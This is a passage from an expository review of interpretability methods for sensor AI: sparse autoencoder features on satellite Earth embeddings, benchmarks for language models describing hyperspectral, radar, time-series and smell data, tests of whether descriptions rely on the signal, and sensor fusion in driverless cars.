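To interpret the features, Benson and colleagues collected 14 maps of subjects such as land cover, roads, soils and landforms, and merged their overlapping classes into 20 concept groups, such as forest, water and cropland. They then measured how well each feature separated a class from everything else. As in the lidar test by Gu and colleagues, the score is the chance that a random pixel of the class ranks above a random pixel outside it, though here ties count as half. Scores below 0.5 were flipped to the same distance above it, so 0.3 became 0.7,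 because a feature that is consistently inactive on water also identifies water. They counted a feature as aligned with a group if it scored at least 0.65 on any class in that group.

By this measure, the median raw AlphaEarth number aligned with 12 of the 20 groups. Of the 672 Matryoshka features that did better than chance on any class, 8% aligned with exactly one group and 80% with none.

It would be easy to conclude that training had found specific concepts, but Benson and colleagues included a comparison that rules this out. They fixed a decoder's 1,024 directions at random and trained only the encoder. Nobody would expect random directions to correspond to forests or lakes, yet these features looked just as specific:

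| AlphaEarth | Features better than chance | Aligned with at most one group | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 672 | 88% | 3.0% |
| BatchTopK | 973 | 94% | 2.7% |
| Frozen random decoder | 974 | 89% | 22% |

The specificity therefore comes from allowing only a few features to be active, regardless of their directions. Training did matter for reconstruction, as the random decoder left about eight times as much of the variation unexplained as BatchTopK. The pattern on Tessera was similar, where the random decoder left 47% unexplained and BatchTopK left 8.4%.

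Accurate reconstruction shows that the features together preserve the embedding's contents, but not that any one of them corresponds to something in the world. The trained features were also not especially good detectors. For each of 13 groups, the researchers picked the most specific feature aligned with it, and these scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.84 for raw numbers chosen the same way. Peng and colleagues report a similar result for language models, where classifiers built on sparse features did no better than those built on the original embeddings. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody had specified than for detecting known ones.

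Some measures slightly favour trained features over random ones. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, studied models that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. They scored features by whether the places that activate them look alike or lie close together. One feature was active in the Amazon rainforest, while another was active for photographs of a wedding canopy and a dance scene, both taken in the Middle East. When Benson and colleagues applied the same scores to AlphaEarth, the trained features did better on average than the random ones. But in visual similarity, the random features' advantage over a feature that is equally active everywhere was 83 to 87% as large as the trained features' advantage.

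### What the 80% means

Of the Matryoshka features, 80% match no group. The arithmetic of the test suggests that most of these have a more ordinary explanation than representing concepts people have yet to discover.

Take a feature that is active on a share p of a group's pixels and nowhere else, which is as specific as a feature can be. A random pixel from the group beats a random other pixel with probability p. Otherwise both activations are zero and the tie counts half, so the score is

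p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

To reach 0.65, p must be at least 0.3. But if 16 of 1,024 features are active at a typical pixel, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels.

Suppose forest covers 30% of the land and a feature perfectly marks pine plantations, which cover 1.6% of the land. The feature is active on about 5% of forest pixels, so its score for forest is about 0.53. It would count as matching nothing, even though "pine plantation" is an ordinary phrase that describes it exactly. A feature with average activity that was active only within one class could pass only if that class covered less than about 5% of the land.

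The random decoder supports this reading. Of its 974 features, 740 (76%) matched no group. If unmatched features represented undiscovered concepts, random directions would have revealed hundreds of them.

Location probably accounts for some of the unmatched features too. The six strongest Matryoshka features carried 40% of the total squared activation, and they mostly encoded which part of the world a pixel was in. A concept found on several continents may be split among regional features, each too rarely active to pass. Benson and colleagues say an unmatched feature may represent something their maps lack, or nothing a reader would name. Researchers would need finer maps or site visits to tell these cases apart, and would then have to find words for any new concept.

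### Vegetation types and unfamiliar regions

Benson and colleagues also tried two practical uses. One was to divide a broad class into types without labels. They picked three features that were active mainly on woody vegetation and, for each, took the 2,000 patches where it was most active. For one feature, 80% of these patches had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 91% had a subarctic or cool continental climate. The third tended to be active on dry savanna and shrubland.

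The features failed a stricter test, although their maps look convincing. The researchers divided all forest patches among up to six features and compared the result with 50 random divisions into compact regions of the same sizes. The features did not match maps of natural vegetation or biomes significantly better than the random divisions did (p = 0.14 and p = 0.31). Climate and vegetation change gradually across the globe, so almost any compact region will have a typical climate. The three features may separate kinds of vegetation or just parts of the world.

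Features from the random decoder were even more concentrated, with 98 to 99% of their top patches in the chosen climates, but they covered fewer regions. The random dry-savanna feature covered the Sahel but not southern Africa, South America or Australia. The trained features also varied within a patch, whereas the random ones were active on almost every pixel of their top patches. These differences favour training, but Benson and colleagues did not measure them.

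The other use was to warn people when a model is given data unlike its training data. A standard method measures how far a new pixel's embedding lies from those of the nearest training pixels. If one number in the embedding encodes both water and trees, a lake could appear close to a forest, and people using a model trained on forests would get no warning. Sparse features might separate water from trees.

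The researchers trained a simple model to predict tree height and tested it on 88 sets of places increasingly far from the training data, in distance or in climate. A good warning of error ranks the places by how wrong the predictions are. Distances between sparse features did this better than distances between raw AlphaEarth embeddings in 77 of the 88 tests, and better than distances between raw Tessera embeddings in 75. When the model predicted elevation, the figures were 41 and 49, close to the 44 expected by chance.

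Benson and colleagues suggest that tree height depends on vegetation type, which a few features can indicate, while elevation varies within every type. On AlphaEarth, an untrained random sparse code did as well on tree height, so the success there owed little to learned concepts. On Tessera, the random code achieved about a third of the gain. Benson and colleagues conclude that neither use is reliable enough for practice.

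### Checking features against dated events

It is hard to separate a feature's meaning from its location using a map of only one year. Young and Keshav, who both helped to create Tessera, therefore trained a separate autoencoder for each region and looked for features that changed over time as the ground changed.

In Iowa, for example, one feature corresponded to corn and another to soy. On fields that switched from corn to soy between 2020 and 2021, the share of pixels with an active corn feature fell from 82% to 5%, while the share with an active soy feature rose from 5% to 83%. Because the locations were the same in both years, the features must have responded to something about the crop.

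For fire, they started with the 2021 Dixie Fire in California. For each feature and year, they subtracted the average activation on unburned pixels from the average on burned ones. They kept the 32 of 1,024 features for which this difference was large in the year after the fire, small in every year before it, and much smaller by the third year after. As a group, these features also peaked in the year after each of three other Californian fires that weren't used to select them.

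Young and Keshav repeated the procedure for storms, logging, landslides, new reservoirs and other changes on six continents. The selected groups of features dated 85% of the remaining events to the expected period of one or two years. The lowest rate was 62%, for Australian fires, compared with 37% for random groups of features from the same autoencoder. This comparison shows that the selection worked, but not that training was necessary, because a frozen random decoder might also contain features that change after a fire.

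The features reflected changes to the land but not their causes. A low-intensity, deliberately set fire activated the wildfire features only weakly, so activation reflected the fire's severity. But storms, bark beetles and harvesting all remove trees abruptly, and the features could not distinguish wind and beetle damage from harvesting. Someone who had studied only harvested forests might have labelled these features "logging", which would have been wrong wherever a storm had removed the trees.

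Labels for single features are also fragile. When Young and Keshav retrained the Dixie autoencoder from five random starting points, individual features often changed direction. The best matches between runs had a typical similarity of 0.63, where 1 means identical. The average direction of the whole fire group stayed almost the same, with a similarity of 0.93 to 0.96, so a label for the group is more reliable than a label for any single feature in it.

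The two products also preserved different information, though both learned largely from the same satellites. For 21 small fires in the southeastern United States, where plants quickly covered the burned ground, the procedure found 15 features in Tessera and none in AlphaEarth. But corn and soy were more than twice as far apart in AlphaEarth as in Tessera, relative to the variation within each crop. Young and Keshav suspect these differences come from how each model treats time during training.

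### What changes when a feature is removed

All the evidence so far is correlational, even if the timing matches well. A feature can follow fires without affecting anything computed from the embedding, just as band B predicted the earlier model's output even though the model didn't use it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states the general rule that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring what happens to the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that a feature more strongly associated with a behaviour need not have a larger effect on it.

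Young and Keshav did carry out one such intervention, subtracting the contribution of the 32 fire features from the Dixie embeddings and rerunning a linear probe that detected burned land. The probe's accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, whereas removing 32 random features had almost no effect, so the probe evidently relied on the fire features in particular. Removing the fire features did not harm probes for slope direction or for trees versus grass.

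The comparison with random features may make the result look stronger than it is. With 16 of 1,024 features active at a pixel, a random set of 32 would contain an average of only 0.5 active features, so removing it would barely change the embedding. A stronger control would remove features with an equally large total contribution, which is one of the checks Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend.

The experiment also tests the probe more than it tests Tessera. The embedding is Tessera's final output, so Tessera has no later layer that could use the fire features. In a complete system such as the people counter, researchers could change part of the embedding and see whether the count changed.

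Even then, the result could mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a language model's answer by activating a route the model did not normally use, so it did not reveal how the model usually reached its answer. Removing a feature that the model does use can also change nothing if another feature can take its place, as with the radar model's torso and legs.

### Thermal spectra of simulated air

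Outside Earth embeddings, the evidence is thinner. *Set-Based Transformer for Atmospheric Compensation in Standoff LWIR Hyperspectral Imaging* (Perez, Quintero and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a network that processes 256-band thermal spectra. A thermal camera on the ground records the infrared an object emits, plus radiation from the sky that the object reflects. The air between the object and the camera absorbs part of both and emits infrared of its own. The network receives spectra of the same object from up to seven distances, between 30 and 390 metres, and estimates the air's effects so that software can remove them.

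The autoencoder had 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time. Several features each responded most strongly to spectra from similar parts of the world, although the network never received a location. Perez and colleagues take this as a sign that the network groups atmospheres with similar physical conditions.

That is plausible, because air in the humid tropics absorbs infrared differently from desert air. But the paper maps only two features, and Lamsiyah and colleagues rank examples chosen for high activation as the weakest kind of evidence. The study also has no random decoder for comparison and no intervention. Benson and colleagues' random features were regional too, so clusters on a map are weak evidence of what training achieved.

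The team could have run a better check, because the spectra were simulated from known values of temperature, humidity and ozone at each level of the air. Satellite researchers rarely know the physical quantities behind their data so exactly. They could have tested directly whether a feature varied with humidity, for instance, and whether it still did so among places at the same latitude.

### Layers with a mathematical meaning

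*Towards White-Box Deep Wireless Sensing* (Zhang, Wang and Wu, 2026) introduces RF-CRATE, a network whose layers were designed with a stated purpose, rather than interpreting a finished network. RF-CRATE recognises gestures, gaits and other movements from the way people disturb Wi-Fi or radar signals. It uses complex numbers throughout, so it keeps both the strength and the phase of the signal.

The design starts from an expression that a good embedding should make large:

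R(Z) − R_c(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Z contains the embeddings of all the pieces of a signal. R(Z) is roughly the number of bits needed to store them to a fixed precision, so it grows as they spread out. R_c(Z) is the number needed if the software stores them within several smaller subspaces, each with its own set of directions. ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, and λ sets how heavily the expression penalizes them. The expression is large when the embeddings are varied overall, compact within each subspace and mostly zero.

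Zhang and colleagues worked out the steps that would increase this expression and made each step a layer. One layer compresses the embeddings into the subspaces, and the next pushes small values to zero. An engineer can therefore say what any layer is for, which is impossible with most networks.

The network fulfils this purpose only approximately, however. The derivation replaces some exact steps with simpler ones and lets training choose a grid of weights that the theory would restrict. Training also adjusts the network mainly to give correct answers, not to maximise the expression. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found largely unrelated subspaces with few large values in a trained gesture recogniser, as intended. RF-CRATE correctly identified 82.1% of gestures in a standard Wi-Fi set, compared with 84.3% for the best conventional network. Its errors in locating people's joints by radar were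 about twice those of the best competitor.

We can know that a layer compresses a signal without knowing whether one of its subspaces represents a hand, a speed or an echo from the wall. In RF-CRATE, every gesture activated nearly all the subspaces, so none of them detected only one gesture. To see which subspaces mattered most, Zhang and colleagues summarised each recording by the energy in each subspace and assigned it to the gesture with the most similar average. This method was 81.3% accurate. Accuracy fell to 79.3% without the two most specialised subspaces and to 81.1% without the two least specialised. The difference is small, and the subspaces were removed only from the summaries, so the test does not show how RF-CRATE itself would perform without them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet interpret the network's internal workings.

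Their clearest finding about a particular gesture came from an ordinary plot of the network's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of a signal. For most gestures, the weights were low at zero frequency, where echoes from walls and furniture appear, and followed the stages of the movement. A clap is short, so the software fills the rest of the recording with zeros. For claps, the network gave high weight to the point where the signal stopped and the zeros began, which identifies a clap by its length rather than by how the hands move.

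## Putting sensor readings into words

A multimodal language model can describe a sensor's readings in whole sentences and answer follow-up questions, so readers don't need a colour key, heatmap or list of features. But errors may be harder to spot, because a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one.

### How a language model receives sensor data

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. From the whole sequence, it predicts the next token. Sensor readings can join the sequence if engineers convert them into lists of the same length, which takes two steps:

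e = E(x)

h = Pe

The encoder E turns the reading x into embeddings. The projection P, which may be a single grid of weights, converts each embedding to the length that the language model uses. The model then processes the converted embeddings, h, alongside the tokens of the question.

Engineers train the system on pairs of questions and answers. The loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | h, q, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

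where q is the question, y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the correct answer, and p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token after receiving the earlier ones. If the answer is a single token, a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

*HyperGPT* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects hyperspectral images to Qwen3.5, an existing multimodal model, by treating the bands like frames of a video. Three neighbouring bands make up one colour frame and two frames make up a block, so a 103-band image becomes 18 blocks. HyperGPT records the average wavelength of each block in nanometres, where the original model would record the time of a frame. Added layers compare blocks at the same spot in the image. Another addition estimates the slope of the spectrum by dividing the change in signal between a block's two frames by the gap in wavelength between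 them.

The team kept Qwen3.5's own weights fixed and trained the added parts, including the projection and a small set of adjustments to the language layers, on 100,918 questions and answers. The loss doesn't depend on how the system arrives at an answer. If the answer to most training questions about a certain kind of field is "maize", the system can reduce its loss by learning to answer "maize" for that kind of field, whatever the spectrum contains.

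### The scene, the signal and the computation

A sentence about sensor data can describe the scene, the signal or the computation behind the answer. For the radar and the person by the road, the three might be:

| Sentence | What it describes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "A person is walking towards the car." | The scene | Look, or use another sensor |
| "An echo 20 metres away is approaching at 1.4 metres per second." | The signal | Compare it with the radar's record |
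| "The swinging legs identified it as a person." | The computation | Remove the echoes from the legs and run the model again |

The first two sentences can be true while the third is false. The model might have relied on the torso rather than the legs, or on the fact that most slow-moving objects beside roads in its training data were people. An answer can easily mix all three kinds of sentence, and a reader who confirms that a person was there may then also trust the remark about the legs.

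Researchers mostly test sentences about the scene and the signal, because they can score the answers against a map or a measurement. A high score shows that the system's answers are usually right, but not that any reason it gives for them is true.

### Thermal images read as photographs

In 2024, multimodal models often treated images from other sensors as ordinary photographs. *SPARK* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 6,248 questions about photographs, thermal images, X-ray images and depth images, whose pixels record distance. The models could generally describe an image, but the weaker ones did much worse on questions that depended on how the sensor works.

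Yu and colleagues then added a sentence before each question telling the model which sensor had made the image. On questions about how thermal sensing works, accuracy rose from 51% to 81% for the model LLaVA-1.5 and from 65.5% to 97% for another model, TroL. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved from 92% to 94% on thermal images and from 85.8% to 99.6% on depth images. Scores on X-rays rose by at most 3.3 percentage points.

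The models could identify the sensor even without being told, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the models had relevant knowledge but did not fully use it. The extra sentence may also have let the models answer without using the image, since knowing that thermal cameras record emitted heat is enough to rule out an option about reflected sunlight.

The same group later made the wrong options harder to reject by including answers that would be plausible to someone who misunderstood the sensor (Chung, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding*). GPT-4o scored 33.6% on their questions about the physical meaning of depth images and 69.7% on those about thermal images. The images and questions also differed from SPARK's, so the wrong options may not explain the whole drop in scores. In one example, InternVL2 correctly identified a thermal camera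 but wrongly attributed the bright areas to reflected sunlight.

### Questions about hyperspectral images

*Beyond RGB*, first released in April 2026, introduced HM-Bench, a set of 19,337 questions about 2,178 hyperspectral images. Some ask whether or where a type of land cover appears, and others ask about mixtures of materials, plant health or changes between two dates. Software derived most of the answers from maps and measurements. Language models drafted another 6,980 questions, and experts rejected 1,445 of these, about a third of them because the data did not support the content.

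The 17 models averaged 38.90% with the natural-colour picture alone and 40.95% when the team also gave them the principal components and the written report described earlier. Random guessing would score 25.13%.

A simple correction for guessing makes these figures easier to interpret. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is

s = k + (1 − k)g

where g is the score from guessing, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g). By this measure, the models knew about 18% of the answers from the ordinary colours and 21% with everything. Real models have partial knowledge too, so k is only a rough guide.

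Not all of that small gain came from invisible light. In a closer comparison on three models, using principal components calculated from all the bands instead of only the visible ones raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. Filling in a report that had been left blank added 0.15 to 2.9 points, although it made all three models worse at detecting whether something was present. Instructions on how to combine the inputs improved five models by 2.8 points on average, so the wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the infrared data.

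These scores leave open whether language models can learn to interpret spectra. The models received up to 12 principal components as small grey images, which may not contain enough information to reach an answer that experts could confirm from the full data. The scores also depend on which places were chosen. Averaging by scene instead of by question lowered the result for 13 models from 39.7% to 36.7% (95% interval 30.8% to 42.5%).

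Of the three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 44.0% and GPT-5.4-Mini 44.3% with all three inputs, while Grok-4 scored 43.7% without the written report but only 39.5% with it. InternVL3.5-14B, whose weights are public, scored highest at 45.1%. Stronger commercial models have appeared since, and these results are a poor guide to their performance.

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues tested HyperGPT on their own set of 20,000 questions, HyperBench. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but some about whether something is present have only two. The comparison models were small, with one to seven billion parameters. Six of the eight without hyperspectral training scored between 26% and 30%. The other two scored about 15% because some images were too long for them to process, and the team counted those questions as wrong.

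The table compares some of these models with versions trained on Xu and colleagues' questions. The last three columns cover whether a region contains unusual pixels, where those pixels are, and what materials are mixed within a pixel or region.

| Model | All questions | Anomaly present | Anomaly location | Mixed materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | 26.6% | 70.3% | 26.4% | 23.9% |
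| InternVL3.5-4B, untrained | 30.1% | 52.1% | 23.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained | 49.3% | 97.6% | 15.4% | 19.6% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, trained | 57.9% | 100% | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| HyperGPT-2B | 63.0% | 100% | 35.5% | 39.9% |
| HyperGPT-4B | 68.7% | 100% | 49.0% | 46.0% |

HyperGPT's design clearly helped, since Qwen3.5-2B and HyperGPT-2B share a base model and training questions. Most of the difference between them came from arranging the bands like a video, which raised accuracy from 49.3% to 57.9% before Xu and colleagues added the other parts.

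The anomaly results are odd, however. The trained Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 almost always identified correctly whether a region contained unusual pixels, but they located those pixels less often than random guessing among four options would. The training questions may have contained some other clue to whether anomalies were present, such as a difference in how the team chose regions with and without them. Asking the same questions without the images would show whether such a clue exists.

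The trained InternVL3.5 scored higher than HyperGPT-4B on questions about the shape of a spectrum, 80.7% to 76.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these questions can be answered from the curves supplied with them, without the full image. One such task is to identify the band with the highest value in a pixel. Ordinary software can do this without error, and Xu and colleagues used such calculations to produce the answer key. For sentences about the signal, it would often be safer to have software calculate the number and use the language model only to phrase it.

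On HM-Bench, HyperGPT-4B scored 43.0%, or about 24% after the correction for guessing. Its raw score was 1.3 percentage points higher than that of its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, a difference of roughly 255 questions. On HyperBench, the gain was 40 points. The smaller version gained 11.8 points on HM-Bench, but its base model had scored close to chance.

The larger model may therefore have learned mainly how to answer HyperBench's types of question. Xu and colleagues describe the HM-Bench result as strong generalisation to unseen datasets, but some of the places in HM-Bench, including Salinas, Pavia Centre and Hermiston, also supplied training questions for HyperGPT.

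Neither HM-Bench nor HyperBench tests models' explanations of how they reached their answers. HM-Bench tells models to answer its multiple-choice questions with only the letter of an option, and none of HyperBench's 34 kinds of question asks for such an explanation.

### Describing curves over time

Wearable monitors, gas sensors and many other instruments produce curves instead of images. *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (Chen, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIP, which connects these curves to a small language model. Its encoder cuts each curve into short pieces and condenses the whole recording into 65 embeddings. One summarizes the recording so that it can be matched with a sentence, and the language model uses the other 64 to write.

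SLIP learned from more than 600,000 recordings with captions about their statistics, shape and meaning. It was trained both to match each recording with its own caption and to write that caption. Accuracy on later questions fell by 15.8 percentage points when Chen and colleagues left caption writing out of training, and by 6.0 when they left out matching.

After further training on questions, SLIP answered 99.75% of basic questions about curves correctly. It scored 64.4% at recognising activities from motion sensors, 74.2% at identifying stages of sleep and 37.2% on questions about electrocardiograms. It did better than the other models of similar size on all four tasks.

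Chen and colleagues had SLIP choose the best description for each recording in 11 sets of recordings, without any labelled examples from the set being tested. It was right 39.4% of the time on average, while a linear probe trained on the same encoder's embeddings was right 77.1% of the time. The probe had an advantage, since its labelled examples also taught it how common each class was. Even so, the embeddings contained information that went unused when SLIP matched recordings to sentences.

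Learning from captions may also remove detail from the embeddings themselves. On average, SLIP's probe did better than the probes of models trained without language, but it scored 0.5 points below the best of them on sleep stages and 2.1 points below on heart conditions. Chen and colleagues attribute these gaps to captions that leave out the fine shape of a waveform, which both tasks require. The gaps are small, but the explanation is reasonable, because few people describing a recording would mention a notch lasting a few hundredths of a second.

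Scores for free descriptions are harder to interpret than scores for multiple-choice answers. Chen and colleagues used standard measures of how closely a caption resembles a reference caption in wording or meaning. Suppose the reference is "the signal rises steadily and then levels off" and the model writes "falls" instead of "rises". Seven of the eight words still match, although the description gets the main change wrong.

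In three of the four question sets, the model must write out its reasoning before it answers. The accuracy figures count only the final answer, so the written reasoning may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached that answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that analyses of faithfulness "remain largely absent" for language models that describe sensor data.

### Testing whether the words depend on the signal

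A language model is trained on a great deal of text about roads, crops and heartbeats, so it can often write a plausible description without using the sensor readings. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026), a paper on video models, warns that a language model attached to an encoder can produce fluent and accurate descriptions from its own knowledge, even if the encoder contributes little. A good description therefore cannot establish what the encoder's embeddings contain.

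The simplest check is to ask the model the same questions without the sensor data. Suppose 80% of the pedestrians in a radar test are approaching. A model that always answers "approaching" scores 80% without any radar data. If it scores 85% with the data, the radar has added only five percentage points, even though 85% is well above the 50% expected from a coin toss. HM-Bench applied this check to part of the input by comparing a blank report with a full one.

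A blank record, like an unrealistic reference input, may make the model respond in a way it never would in use. Swapping avoids this by giving the model a real reading from a different scene. The tester picks two scenes with different correct answers, such as one person approaching and one walking away, and exchanges their radar records while keeping the questions and any camera pictures the same. If the answers change with the records, the model is using the radar; otherwise it is relying on the pictures, the wording or its general expectations.

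A swap changes many things at once, so it cannot show which part of the reading mattered. To find out, a tester can alter one physical quantity. If software doubles the phase shifts between chirps in the echo of the person approaching at 1.4 metres per second, the record corresponds to an approach at 2.8 metres per second, and the model should report faster movement at the same distance. If the software reverses the shifts, the model should report that the person is moving away. The tester should also include changes that should not affect the description, such as adding the same phase to every echo in the record, which leaves all distances and speeds unchanged.

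For hyperspectral images, metamers make an especially good test. A tester can replace the infrared bands in a healthy leaf's spectrum with those of green paint and leave the visible bands unchanged. The natural-colour picture stays the same, so any change in the description must come from the infrared. If the model still describes healthy vegetation, it is relying on the green colour. Collections of real objects can supply similar pairs. The CAVE collection, one of HyperBench's sources, contains real and fake versions of the same foods, though its spectra cover only visible light.

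These tests work for sentences about the scene and the signal, but a sentence about the model's computation needs a different test. If the sentence attributes the model's answer to a person's swinging legs, the tester can remove the legs' signal from the radar record, once with the torso's signal left in and once with it removed too. Both versions are needed because the legs or the torso alone may be enough to produce the answer. If removing the legs doesn't change the answer in either case, the explanation is wrong.

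Liu takes another approach, which uses no language model. A small program sorts a video encoder's embeddings into eight groups, each marked by a symbol, without any labels or text. The symbols occurred at different rates for different kinds of action, but they conveyed at most 0.12 of a possible 3 bits of information about the kind of action. Because the program uses no text, its symbols cannot take any meaning from written language, and they mean nothing to a person until someone works out what each one corresponds to.

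### Why "smells fruity" describes a person

Descriptions of smell can confuse the sensor's signal with a human response to the same substance. In *SmellNet*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2026) used six channels of inexpensive gas sensors to record 50 nuts, spices, herbs, fruits and vegetables, each for ten minutes on six occasions. Their best model identified the right food 63.3% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Its training also used laboratory data on the compounds in each food.

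"This is a cashew" is a sentence about the scene, and SmellNet's labels can confirm it. Sentences about the signal need more care, because channel names such as "carbon monoxide" and "ethanol" are the manufacturer's calibration labels, and each channel responds to many gases. Spices produced much higher readings on the ethanol channel than other foods did, which helps a model recognise spices but does not show that they were giving off ethanol. A language model that had only the channel names to interpret the readings could easily conclude that they were.

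"Smells fruity" is a different kind of statement because it describes how people respond. Some models predict such words from a molecule's structure, usually represented as a network of atoms and bonds. They estimate how well each word on a fixed list fits the molecule's smell, and they learn this from the ratings of people who have sniffed the molecules. Feng and colleagues list two collections of such ratings, the Dravnieks Atlas with about 21,300 and the DREAM Challenge with about 10,000. SmellNet contains no human ratings.

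A vapour affects the nose and the sensor separately. In the nose, it binds to receptors, and the person then chooses a word for the smell. In a metal-oxide sensor, it changes the electrical resistance. A model trained to connect resistance with words learns which ones occur together in its training data, but they may not occur together elsewhere. For example, some gas sensors respond strongly to carbon monoxide, which people cannot smell. If that response resembled the one to ripe bananas, the model would describe odourless, poisonous air as fruity. The model could also miss a smell, because people can smell some sulphur compounds at concentrations too low for a cheap sensor to detect.

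Models that predict odour words from molecules can't simply replace the sensor, because they need the molecule's identity as input, and an electronic nose usually records a mixture without identifying its components. A more accurate sentence would be "these readings resemble those from ripe bananas", which describes the signal. "People would probably call this fruity" is also acceptable if the system has learned from human ratings, because it makes clear whose response the system is predicting.

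### Whether machines' concepts need new words

Using a human word for a machine's category can mislead even when no human sense is involved. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume, without trying to prove it, that people and AI systems divide up the world differently, and argue that people will need new words for the systems' concepts. One of their examples is a single unit in a language model, which OpenAI called a "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume the unit matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has yet found.

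The satellite features that responded to both harvesting and storm damage fit this argument well, because the name "logging" implied that harvesting was the cause, and a made-up name would not have.

Hewitt and colleagues also expect new words to make communication more efficient. A useful word ignores enough detail to apply in many situations, but not so much that it applies to everything. It also combines with other words, so people can ask for more of something, less of it or the same thing somewhere else. A complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed for this kind of communication, and a record of its inputs and outputs alone is not detailed enough.

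Their experiments provide limited support. They added new words to a language model by training a list of numbers for each word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word controlled the length of the model's responses, another made them more varied, and a third stood for the model's own judgement of what makes a good response. The first two show that a new word can steer a model, but people already have words for length and variety. The third is closer to a machine's concept. All three concern text, however, so they are weak evidence about concepts that come from radar or infrared data.

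The chess program AlphaZero provides better evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar concept. Hewitt and colleagues cite work in which four top grandmasters learned ideas extracted from the program. But the grandmasters could see the same board positions that AlphaZero was given and already knew the rules, so they didn't have to learn about anything their senses couldn't detect.

One objection to coining new words is that people can combine existing words into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be too cumbersome for regular use, as if someone had to explain what a house is each time they mentioned one. They are therefore defending new words as abbreviations for meanings that ordinary language might be able to express.

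A more serious difficulty is teaching people what a new word means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that the concept must be close enough to what the learner already knows. For a feature that separates two crops, a teacher could show photographs of fields where the feature is active and fields where it is not. Examples of a pattern in the phase of radar echoes would first have to be converted into pictures or sounds. If the display shows readings that the model distinguishes as the same, as with the two brown surfaces, an example of the new word and a counterexample could look identical.

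Engineers have coined words for unfamiliar signals before, including "speckle", "layover" and "micro-Doppler". People can learn these terms from examples, but they can also learn what causes the effects. Layover, for instance, occurs because the radar signal has a shorter path to the top of a tower than to its base. A feature inside a network may have no such simple explanation. It may also change with retraining, as Young and Keshav's individual features often did, so a word for it could lose its meaning in the next version.

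Researchers can test whether people understand a new word for a model's feature by having them study labeled examples and then predict whether the feature will be active for new readings. If they do no better than people who studied the same examples with the labels shuffled, they have learned the word but not the concept.

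## Finding which sensor a combined system relied on

A driverless car usually combines data from lidar, radar and cameras into a single list of the objects around it. If the car brakes for a person by the road, an engineer may need to know which sensor the detection depended on, perhaps because one has started to fail. How easily the engineer can find out depends on at what stage the system combines the data.

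### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Combining several sensors to produce one output is known as sensor fusion. If x_L is the lidar data and x_C is the camera image, the three main designs are:

early: y = f(x_L, x_C)

intermediate: y = f(E_L(x_L), E_C(x_C))

late: y = g(f_L(x_L), f_C(x_C))

In early fusion, one network f receives the measurements from both sensors. For example, software can give each lidar point the colour of the camera pixel that covers the same spot. The point on the person by the road becomes (18.2, −8.3, 0.9, 0.12, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), where the last three numbers represent the dark red of the person's coat. *SARFusion* (2026) warns that methods which project image data onto lidar points are sensitive to misalignment. Here, misalignment might give the point the colour of the verge instead.

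In intermediate fusion, each sensor has its own encoder, and the network combines the resulting embeddings. Many camera-lidar systems place both sets of embeddings on a shared top-down grid of the scene, then merge them cell by cell.

In late fusion, f_L and f_C are complete detectors, one for lidar and one for the camera, and g combines their outputs. If the lidar detector gives the person a score of 0.9, the camera detector gives 0.3, and g averages them, the result is 0.6. An engineer can read both scores and see that the detection came mainly from the lidar.

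Early and intermediate fusion produce no separate score for each sensor. An early-fusion network makes one decision from mixed data. With intermediate fusion, the lidar has its own embedding, but this doesn't state whether the lidar detected anything. An engineer could train a probe to predict from the embedding whether a person is present, but the system itself did not use that prediction to make its decision.

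Late fusion is easier to inspect but can be less accurate, because neither detector can use the other sensor's details. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) compared the designs by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. A late-fusion system scored 66.7 out of 100, while four systems that combined embeddings scored between 67.3 and 72.1. The lidar detector on its own scored 65.5.

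### What each sensor could have detected

Cao and colleagues also ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same street scenes, and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found 31.2%. The share that only the camera detector found was 16.8% for traffic cones but 2.9% for trucks. Across all objects, this share peaked at 11.3% between 10 and 30 metres, where small objects return few laser points but still show up clearly in an image. At that range, only the lidar detector found 22.8% of objects, about twice as many.

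These figures depend on the two detectors and describe what each sensor could contribute. A fusion network might not use the camera's data even where that data alone would have been enough.

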